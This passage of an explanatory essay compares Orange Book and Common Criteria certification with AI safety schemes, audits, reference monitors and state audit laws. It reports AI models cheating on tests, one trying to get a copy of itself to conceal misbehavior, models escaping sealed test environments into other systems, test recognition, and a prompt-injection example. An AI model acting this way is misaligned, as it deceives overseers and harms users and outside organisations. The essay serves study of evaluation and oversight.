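Manufacturers often waited longer. Laboratories told GAO that a company took about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could start, and laboratories usually timed an evaluation only from when they signed the contract. If Schaffer's figures also start there, a company new to the process might have waited 18 to 30 months for an EAL4 certificate.

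Evaluations did find faults. NIAP officials told GAO that nearly all products had software flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory had found mistakes in the documentation of all 90 products it had examined. Schaffer gave lower figures, with testing removing exploitable flaws from 30 percent of products and adding or extending security features in about 40 percent. The two accounts are compatible if most of the flaws were too minor for an attacker to exploit.

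If an EAL4 evaluation produced the average two or three fixes, the manufacturer paid between $100,000 and $375,000 for each. These figures exclude the value of any lasting improvement in how the company worked, which six of the seven manufacturers GAO visited said they had seen. They also don't account for repairs that manufacturers could avoid. When a laboratory found a flaw in a feature, the manufacturer could withdraw that feature from the evaluation and still sell it as part of the product.

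According to Schaffer, every product that had completed an evaluation by then had passed. Shostack pointed out that a company could keep correcting its product and resubmitting it, and that only the final report became public. The perfect pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the laboratories were lenient. But with only the final report to read, a buyer couldn't tell a product that had passed easily from one that had needed a year of repairs.

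Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some benefit, most often help in choosing what to buy. Ten complained that the listed products weren't the latest versions, the same problem Windows NT users had faced.

GAO recommended that NIAP consider collecting figures on the flaws that evaluations found and fixed. The laboratories had this information, but their nondisclosure agreements with manufacturers kept it from NIAP. GAO suggested publishing summaries that wouldn't identify anyone. The Defense Department agreed but never carried out the recommendation. In 2007 it explained that NIAP had a limited budget and had concentrated on reorganizing its oversight and arranging to charge manufacturers fees.

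By then the program's future was in doubt. In a 2006 study for the Defense Department, *Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)*, Larsen, Burton and colleagues set out six options, the first of which was to abolish the program. Wesley Higaki, who managed product certification at Symantec, told GCN (2007), "We're just going through the motions." In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Shapiro, the critic of the Windows 2000 certificate, called the scheme sound and somewhat beneficial but not cost-effective.

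Members of the recognition arrangement also had doubts. In 2008 David Martin, who chaired the board that developed the criteria, presented *CCDB Work items and development approach*, a set of slides on what manufacturers and users wanted changed. The slides referred to a "waterfall pretence", in which manufacturers had to supply documents showing that a product had moved in order from general design to detailed design to code, although few companies still worked that way. Shaun Gilmore of the American scheme made the same complaint at that year's conference. His *Evidence Based Approach* (2008) reported that companies kept producing evidence only for the evaluation and often paid outsiders to write it. Orange Book evaluators had prompted the same practice twenty years earlier.

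Martin's board wanted evaluators to talk directly to developers, read the code and study how the company fixed flaws after release. It also wanted users to learn from the reports about a product's strengths and remaining risks, not just that it had passed. But Martin listed evaluators' skills as a difficulty for three of his five main proposals, and they had been a difficulty for the NCSC too.

### Whether certified products resisted attack better

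Lipner makes the more damaging claim that evaluated products fared no better under attack than any others, which he says became evident once an industry of vulnerability hunters emerged in the late 1990s. He cites Martin's presentation, but the slides contain no figures on attacks and don't make the comparison.

Lipner may still be right, since he ran Microsoft's work on secure development and saw a great many attacks on evaluated products. But nobody seems to have published the comparison needed to settle the matter, between certified products and uncertified ones of the same type and popularity. As with B2 and C2 systems, popularity would distort a simple count of break-ins. The makers of widely used products are also the most likely to pay for a certificate, so certification could look useless even if it helped. Someone would also have to check whether each attack used a feature inside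 the Security Target, since the evaluators hadn't examined the rest.

Richard Smith, a former evaluation engineer at the security company Secure Computing, had studied trends in product evaluation. He believed that evaluation makes products more secure and that the real question for manufacturers is whether it is worth the money (Jackson, 2007, *The Common Criteria*). The fixes that GAO recorded support his view that evaluation improves security, although removing two or three flaws may make little difference to a product that has hundreds.

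Roger Schell has claimed that, at the highest levels of assurance, at least six operating systems with security kernels ran for years against hostile governments "without a single reported security patch". Aesec, which Schell co-founded, quotes this claim in a paper promoting its own kernel (Aesec, 2017). These systems had few users, and outside researchers had little chance to examine them, so some flaws may have gone unreported.

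Products certified at high levels have sometimes had serious flaws. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic reported that security chips from the German company Infineon generated encryption keys that an attacker could break. Some of the affected devices were certified at EAL5+. Estonia had to replace the keys on about 750,000 identity cards because of the flaw.

On this evidence, evaluation removed some flaws and missed others, including at high evaluation levels. No one knows how much safer it made the average product, partly because the American scheme never collected the figures that GAO asked for.

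### The American turn to narrow profiles

From October 2007, NIAP accepted only products that followed a US government profile or aimed for EAL4 or above, and manufacturers had to name interested customers in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. It later stopped basing its evaluations on assurance levels and required every product to follow an approved profile that specified the tests.

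Lipner reports that the members of the arrangement considered several alternatives and eventually decided that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents brought no benefit. Martin's board had proposed nearly the opposite. It wanted to give evaluators more room for judgement, and the new profiles gave them much less.

In the password example, a traditional EAL4 evaluator would study how the login program worked and think about ways around the lock. Under a narrow profile, the evaluator follows written instructions to enter a set number of wrong passwords, confirm that the account locks and check the audit log for the entry. Two laboratories should get the same result, and a lenient one has less opportunity to overlook a problem. The test is also quick enough to repeat for each new version.

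*Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), by an engineer at the laboratory atsec, argued that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all" and that some members had adopted checklists instead of raising their laboratories' standards. It added that some countries had apparently stopped trusting others' certificates at the levels they used to accept. Laboratories sell expert judgement, so atsec had a commercial reason to object. "No value" is also an overstatement, since a checklist would catch a lock that didn't work. But it wouldn't catch an attack that the profile's writers hadn't thought of, which is why the Orange Book had demanded evidence about design.

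In March 2014 NIAP applied the new approach to operating systems, the products for which the Orange Book had been written. According to Lipner, NIAP said that broad evaluations of general-purpose operating systems didn't provide enough security benefit to justify their cost. NIAP would instead limit evaluations to tightly specified tests of particular features. That year the members also revised the recognition arrangement so that they would automatically accept one another's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the product followed a profile that members had developed together.

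Operating systems continued to receive certificates under the new rules. The revision history in NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) records a major rewrite in August 2015 and four further versions. Oracle had its Linux 7 evaluated against one of these versions and, separately, at EAL1. The EAL1 certificate accompanied a long list of specific tests, although a certificate at that level would once have suggested a product that was not taken seriously.

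### The 2022 edition and the position in 2026

The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria supports both approaches. It kept the seven levels but moved them into a separate part as ready-made packages, and it added a part on how to write specific evaluation methods for a type of product. It also recognized "exact conformance", under which a manufacturer claims exactly what the profile contains. This makes it harder to pad a Security Target with features that no buyer asked for.

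The European Union has its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, the EUCC, which took effect in February 2025 and replaces the separate national schemes. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend mainly on how capable an attacker the evaluators assumed when they looked for vulnerabilities. Private bodies can issue "substantial" certificates, but a national authority generally has to issue or approve "high" ones.

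Two certificates dated 1 June 2026 show how far the two sides have moved apart. Both are listed in sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a database of certified products. One is an American certificate, valid for two years, for the software in a Juniper network switch at EAL1. The other is a French EUCC certificate, valid for five years, for an identity-card program at EAL4+. The difference in level is little evidence of which manufacturer was more careful, because the American scheme no longer offers switch makers a higher level. Canada allows both approaches, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists products aiming for EAL2+ alongside others that follow a profile.

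NIAP's profiles could be so narrow that they tested a product's encryption and ignored what customers bought the product to do. According to atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, since February 2025 a profile has had to cover "core functionality", the main purpose for which the manufacturer markets the product. From 2027, NIAP will also require encryption methods from an NSA list, atsec reports.

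### Where the high levels survive

Smart cards are the main products that still go through evaluation at EAL4 and above in large numbers. Martin, who listed the scheme's faults in 2008, noted that it still handled smart cards well. A bank card or passport chip does a few fixed jobs, and its software is small enough to examine closely. Governments and banks buy cards by the million and can insist on a certificate, so the manufacturer can spread the cost of evaluation over far more sales than Honeywell had with SCOMP. An attacker can also take a card home and probe it with laboratory equipment, so functional tests alone are inadequate.

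In a letter about card payment terminals, Martin explained that laboratories, manufacturers and government staff had worked together on the detailed rules for evaluating smart cards, and that evaluators had to follow them for other countries to recognize a certificate. European governments had a separate agreement to accept one another's high-level certificates for smart cards before the EUCC took over.

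Separation kernels have had less success. A separation kernel divides one computer into compartments and lets information pass between them only along routes the designer has approved. The virtual-machine monitors KVM and VAX had tried to do much the same. The NSA sponsored a demanding profile for separation kernels, and in 2008 a kernel by the American company Green Hills Software received an EAL6+ certificate under it.

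The NSA later withdrew the profile, citing cost, complexity and the difficulty of keeping the assurance up to date on complex commercial computers. A small kernel in an aircraft can run on the same hardware for decades, but the manufacturer of an office workstation may change the processor, graphics card or built-in software every few months. Each time, somebody would have to check that the kernel still kept the compartments apart.

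## Graded levels now used or proposed for AI

Developers of advanced AI models now use graded levels too, and researchers have proposed several more. The meaning of a higher level depends on the scheme. On OpenAI's scale, it means that a model is more dangerous. On the scale from RAND, the research organization where Willis Ware worked, it means that a company protects its models better. On a scale proposed for audits, it means that the auditors had better grounds for their findings. Some developers also write safety cases, which use an argument instead of a scale.

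### How dangerous a model is

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has set four thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision of a policy that the company had rewritten in February, defines them roughly as follows:

- Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1): the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it.
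- Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2): with the model, a well-funded team could develop and use a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.
- Sabotage: people rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: AI could do the work of large teams of top researchers, or speed it up dramatically.

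(The policy doesn't use the CB labels. They come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, records the use of CB-2 in one of them.)

Anthropic used to attach a fixed list of controls to each of its "AI Safety Levels". It now considers such lists too rigid for future models and wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. It also can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate oversight body must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

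The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to apply. AI can meet it by plausibly doubling the rate of progress in a way that makes further acceleration likely. If a developer uses 3 times as much computing power in an ordinary year and makes its methods 3 times as efficient, the combined effect is that of 9 times as much computing power. Two such years give a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer that achieves a factor of 81 in one year has doubled its rate of progress.

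METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes 2, the estimate doesn't show whether the rate of progress had doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

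On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic announced that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true and quotes the company's filing, which based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

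The distinction affects whether outsiders have to review Anthropic's work. Under the July policy, an external reviewer must examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the research threshold. It is unclear whether a finding about future models triggers that duty. NCSC evaluators faced many such questions of wording, and manufacturers had to follow their rulings. Anthropic's policy is interpreted by its own Responsible Scaling Officer.

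OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of AI capability. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a High capability before deploying it. For a model with a Critical capability, it must also do so during development, even if it plans no release. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards.

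OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company couldn't rule out that a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more tests, the company designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release.

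AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was therefore revising its rules while it decided whether Astra had reached the top level. The NCSC had likewise evaluated products against drafts of the Orange Book.

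### How well a company guards its models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels for weights in a 2024 report for RAND. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, says that they identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. The levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers:

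| Level | Whom the defenses should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Organized cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states in most of their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | Leading states in their top-priority operations |

A company claiming a level must show that its controls cover the attacks that level's attacker could carry out. RAND suggested preliminary benchmarks but doesn't issue ratings, and outsiders have little information for judging a company's level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that the current position was not publicly stated anywhere and offered a personal estimate.

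Anthropic uses the scale in its policy, which recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for any developer whose models cross the thresholds for novel weapons or automated research. The company doesn't promise to meet that standard regardless of what competitors do. In late 2026 it postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had built restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. This was a large effort, but the number of fixes doesn't show which attackers the company's defenses would stop.

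In the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, other researchers have started to turn the top level into detailed requirements for data centers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar levels for the methods and know-how that developers use to improve their models.

Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it contains far less data. At 100 bits per second, the rate above which the Defense Department considered a covert channel too fast, one terabyte of weights would take about 2,500 years to leak. A one-page description of a training method would take under three minutes, and an employee could pass it on even faster in conversation.

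### How far to trust an audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the company's systems, procedures and risks as a whole. The levels differ as follows:

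- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for developers of advanced AI.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. The proposal makes it a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction but is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

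Independent auditors would judge the evidence, which might include a model's inner workings, records of how the company trained it and used its computers, and interviews with staff. The auditors would also state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings would lapse when those assumptions no longer held.

The scale rates the audit rather than the company, so auditors working at AAL-2 could conclude, on good evidence, that a company's safeguards were poor. By contrast, a product received an A1 rating only if it passed its evaluation.

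METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests how the scale might apply. METR saw a private version of the company's risk report, much other non-public data and evidence about unreleased models. That seems closer to AAL-2 than a test of one released model would be, but METR studied only the acceleration of research, and AAL-2 requires a broader view of the company. Some of the evidence was also weak, such as the finding from informal polls and interviews that users of the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive.

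Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that redactions had removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, which means readers cannot check those findings.

### Arguments in place of levels

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes this approach to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The argument has eight numbered claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

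Claim 3 is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, the methods used on the models in question and the company's alignment tests. The strongest wording in any of the four is "unlikely", so Claim 3 depends on how well they combine.

Suppose each of the four lines of evidence would miss a badly misaligned model half the time. All four would miss it only one time in 16 if they fail independently, but half the time if they all fail for the same reason. They could share a cause of failure if the model recognizes when people are testing it, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument.

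In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for its largest training runs, and by 18 November its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the company's new processes. OpenAI had learned in July that a model can do harm before its release, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A model now has to pass one safety review before OpenAI's employees can use it for practical work and another before release. OpenAI also tests the isolated environment where it trains models by having teams of its strongest models try to escape and reach the internet. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

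A safety case can address the particular dangers of one system, as Anne-Marie Claybrook's menu would have done in 1982. But two different safety cases are hard to rank, which is the same drawback Roger Schell saw in the menu. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment and recommends that third parties eventually judge the arguments.

### The scales side by side

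The last column of the table is an interpretation and not part of the schemes.

| Scheme | What it grades | Levels | Main evidence | Who judges | Nearest Orange Book counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's thresholds | Danger from models and automated research | Four thresholds, including CB-1 and CB-2 | Tests, internal data and expert judgement | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk index |
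| OpenAI's capability levels | Danger from a model in one field | High and Critical | Tests and expert assessments | OpenAI, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Risk index |
| RAND's security levels | Protection of weights from theft | SL1 to SL5 | Controls against each kind of attack | No official evaluator | Resistance to penetration |
| AI Assurance Levels | Confidence in an audit | AAL-1 to AAL-4 | Records, systems and interviews | Independent auditors | Assurance requirements |
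| Safety cases | None; a reviewer accepts or rejects an argument | None | Claims with supporting evidence | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | The "convincing argument" required at B3 |

The danger thresholds resemble the Yellow Book's risk index because both measure how much protection a situation needs. Any site could calculate its risk index from two published ratings, but Anthropic and METR could reasonably disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. The closest AI equivalent of the Yellow Book's minimum classes is Anthropic's recommendation of SL4, which covers only theft.

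Competition also affects the AI schemes, unlike the index. A site that needed a B2 system still needed one even if a neighboring site ran a weaker one. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the ones with the weakest protections will set the pace.

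On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared thresholds for AI developers, based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be how reliably people can monitor the model.

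Developers could all calculate perplexity in the same way if they agreed on the text. But two models that predict ordinary text equally well may differ in how much they could help someone make a weapon, for instance because one developer removed the relevant biology from its training data. Tests for specific dangers, like those behind CB-1, would still be needed to tell them apart.

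## Which parts of the method carry over to AI certification

Tests were only one part of the Orange Book method. The National Computer Security Center (NCSC) also had a written policy to check a product against, a trusted computing base (TCB) for evaluators to study, an exact version to rate and a procedure for later releases. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, considers whether such evaluation can work for AI. A former Common Criteria evaluator, he traces complaints about slow evaluations and unused configurations to the Orange Book. Other researchers have borrowed the reference monitor to control AI agents, which are programs that let a model use tools such as a web browser or an email account. Most of the closer parallels with Orange Book requirements are inferences rather than claims these researchers make.

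### A policy precise enough to check

The Bell–LaPadula rules compare two labels, so a computer can check every access against them. Common Criteria evaluations also depend on exact claims. For example, a manufacturer lists the encryption methods its product supports, and the evaluator tests each one. Patel points out that a component that learns its behavior from data has no such list. People typically discover its failures rather than identify them as departures from a specification. He finds it unclear what to require even of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories.

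The danger thresholds in AI companies' policies have the same problem. A policy may forbid a model to significantly help someone make a weapon, but an evaluator can't tell from that rule which answers to a chemistry question would break it. The same answer may help a poisoner and a student revising for an exam. Evaluators can write test questions and agree on how to mark them, but a model could pass the test and still break the rule.

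A policy about what an agent may *do* can be much more exact. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps track of the set of tools *T* that an agent holds. In simplified form:

- At the start, *T* is a fixed set of tools.
- A trusted input, such as a command from the user, can add tools to *T*.
- Reading anything untrusted removes a fixed set of tools, *R*, from *T*.
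- The agent may use a tool only if it is in *T*.

Suppose an assistant starts with a browser and an email account, and *R* contains the email account. The user asks it to read a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. Once the assistant has read the page, the monitor blocks every email, whether or not the model follows the hidden instruction. The write rule likewise stopped Trojan horses without having to detect them.

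This policy also shares the write rule's main drawback, because the monitor blocks the assistant even when the user wants it to read the page and email a summary to a colleague. *Kairos* (2026) explains that whether an action is authorized often depends on where the information came from, which a monitor can only estimate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance. Any monitor that can only allow or refuse actions will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. *Kairos* proposes that the monitor instead hold an action in a staging area and decide later whether to let it take effect.

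### A part small enough to analyse

Nobody can completely analyse the weights of a large model, so a model can't meet the third condition for a reference monitor. Several designs therefore leave it out of the TCB:

- *AgentKernel* (2026) treats the model and its application code as untrusted. It relies instead on a security kernel, adapters, cryptographic routines and a monitoring facility inside the operating system.
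- *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) puts a checkpoint in front of a company's cloud services. The services reject any change that doesn't carry the broker's credentials, so the agent can't go around it.
- In *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026), a model can only propose a financial action. A separate mechanism decides whether to issue a temporary authorization for exactly that action.

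The reference monitor is the part of the Orange Book that carries over best. An evaluator could look for a way around a monitor that controls an AI model's access to data and tools, compare the monitor's code with its specification and try to make the monitor fail, without explaining why the model behaves as it does.

The designers still have to show that their monitors meet the three conditions. *Kairos* assumes that its monitor is small and tamperproof. *Authority-Inference Separation* asks for a mechanism "sufficiently small or structured" to evaluate, which is looser than the Anderson panel's requirement that people be able to analyse the mechanism completely.

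*PerMIT* (2026) describes a design that uses machine-checked theorems to protect an agent's long-term memory. Even with a small core, its TCB includes an interpreter, a parser, an audit log and the channel that distinguishes what the user typed from what the user pasted. If an attacker could make pasted text look typed, the theorems would no longer apply. The proofs for A1 systems had the same weakness when a specification left out part of the machine.

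A monitor also can't prevent every kind of harm. It can block a file transfer, but if somebody asks a model how to make a chemical weapon, the answer itself is dangerous, and the monitor can't block every answer because the product exists to answer questions. The developer then has to rely on the model's training or on a second model that screens the answers, and neither model is small enough to analyse completely.

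Containment can also fail. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic's models reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed and then entered other organizations' systems.

### The version tested and the version in use

Patel describes a Common Criteria certificate as a claim about a "frozen pair", meaning one version in one configuration. Windows NT's customers struggled to keep their machines in the rated configuration. Patel notes that customers of cloud software have no such configuration to maintain, because the vendor runs the only deployment and keeps changing it. Most people use the leading AI models as cloud software.

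Small changes may matter more for a model than a new network adapter did for NT. METR (2026) said in a June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it believed the prompts in the surrounding software and the exact wording of a task could affect how often a model cheated on a test. Prompts are therefore part of the configuration, and customers change it when they write their own.

Safeguards also vary between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, and says that the company adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities. An evaluator who found Sol's safeguards adequate would still have to evaluate Luna's separately.

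One advantage of central control is that an AI developer could attach an identifier to each answer for the exact model, safeguards and built-in instructions that produced it. This would be similar to the command Patel recommends, which reports whether a product is in its evaluated configuration. Customers could check the identifier against a certificate, which would be much easier than comparing system files, the method Microsoft advised NT's administrators to use. The identifier wouldn't cover prompts and tools that customers added themselves.

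### Ratings that outlast a release

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July 2026. By 1 September, less than eight weeks later, it had designated its next flagship, Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity. Even an EAL2 evaluation under the Common Criteria took at least four months, according to the American scheme's figures. An evaluation of GPT-5.6 that began on 9 July would have ended in November at the earliest, after OpenAI had designated Astra.

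Patel considers two ways to certify software that changes this often. Evaluators could certify the process that produces the releases and examine a sample of those releases, or certify a small, stable core and accept that everything around it will change. He says either would make a certificate mean less than it does now, and neither exists in a form that a certification scheme could use. Certifying a stable core would suit the monitors described above, because their code need not change whenever the model does.

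The NCSC's Ratings Maintenance Program (RAMP) is harder to apply to AI. A manufacturer's analyst could review a change because the developers could point to the code they had altered. After a developer retrains a model, comparing the old and new weights shows which numbers changed but not, in general, which behaviors changed. Class B2 required tools to confirm that a new version contained only the intended changes, and there is no obvious equivalent for weights.

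Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing each thing on a schedule that depends on how fast it changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture in depth from time to time, review major releases and serious incidents when they happened, and monitor fast-changing behavior automatically. A major release would therefore get a new review instead of keeping the previous version's rating, which is more cautious than RAMP but requires auditors who can work at the developer's pace.

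### Combining a model, a tool and an agent framework

Evaluators might find a model, an email tool and an agent framework each acceptable on its own. The model follows written instructions well, the tool sends whatever message it receives, and the framework passes web pages to the model as text. Together, they let a stranger who controls a web page send email from the user's account. Each part meets its specification, so evaluating them separately may not reveal a fault.

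The Red Book had rules for combining ratings, although McCullough showed that two secure systems could leak when connected. The cascade problem has a counterpart in AI. If an agent that can read confidential files passes notes to another that can post on the web, an attacker may need to mislead each agent only once to get the files out.

Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", which they describe as judging a whole system or company from one component. They want auditors to examine an organization's models, hardware and governance together. This would reduce the risk of missing an interaction but would not provide a rule for calculating a combined rating. Patel describes a similar gap in ordinary Common Criteria testing, which checks requirements one at a time and doesn't prescribe tests of how they interact.

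*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* takes a more promising approach for agents. It places a model-driven agent and a reference agent behind the same monitor and compares the two agent-monitor combinations. But the result would apply only to that monitor and set of tools, so a customer who added another tool would need a new analysis.

### When a model exploits the test

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The model often cheated, either by exploiting flaws in the test environment or by using methods the task forbade. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

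| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of the three robust. If a certification scheme had set the boundary between two grades at 50 hours, Sol's grade would have depended on the scoring rule. METR still concluded that Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment may well have been sound, but another evaluator couldn't reproduce it by rerunning the test.

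A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that this behavior was easy to see, since that suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

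An example shows how much this can weaken a test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden fault, and that a test catches 90 percent of the faulty ones and never fails a sound one. Then 910 models pass, of which 10, or 1.1 percent, are faulty. Now suppose that half the faulty models recognize the test and behave well. The same test catches only 45 of the 100, so 955 models pass and 55 of them, or 5.8 percent, are faulty, which is about five times the earlier rate.

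Common Criteria evaluators face a milder version of this problem. Patel explains that when a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the connection closed but not why. A model's refusal to help with an attack is similarly ambiguous, because the model might refuse every such request or only those that look like a test.

The Orange Book called for evidence about how the developer had built the product as well as test results, and METR wanted both too. It praised OpenAI for not training Sol on its "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. It also said that testing a model before release can't confirm that the model isn't evading monitoring, and that evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems. But records of how a company trained a model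 don't explain the resulting model in the way that a B3 product's design documents explained its code.

### Who can require an audit

The NCSC could rate only the products that manufacturers submitted, and it couldn't make agencies buy them. Illinois has instead put a legal duty on developers through its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The duty applies even if no customer wants an audit, so it avoids the standoff between manufacturers and agencies that held back B2 products.

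The Illinois audit is narrower than an Orange Book evaluation. The auditor reports whether the developer has met the law's requirements for a published safety framework, in which the developer defines its own danger thresholds. A company with lax thresholds could presumably pass by following them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The first-violation maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue limit.

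The law's rules on independence are fairly strong. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report, whereas the full reports of Common Criteria laboratories stay private. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year.

It is unclear how long states will set these rules. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers. Illinois would accept compliance with an equivalent federal scheme if that scheme included independent audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) describes a federal discussion draft that would license auditors and require large developers to hire one twice a year.

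California's two new laws mainly concern assessors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for independent assessments, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry and requires AI auditors to register. The June version of SB 813 had two standards, one for obeying state law and a higher one for systems that substantially exceeded it. This resembled a short grading scale and, like the Orange Book, did not require developers to seek the higher level.

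The shortage of qualified evaluators, which troubled the NCSC from the start, may be worse for AI. The committee quotes a letter opposing AB 1405 in which the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with incomplete standards and too few resources. These groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but the committee accepted that the lack of a framework for auditors was the main obstacle.

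The table compares these arrangements with the NCSC's.

| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | Who chooses the evaluators? | What can a government enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC ratings | No | The center | Purchasing rules, which agencies could waive |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, above the revenue limit | The developer, within rules on independence | The audit and the developer's own framework |
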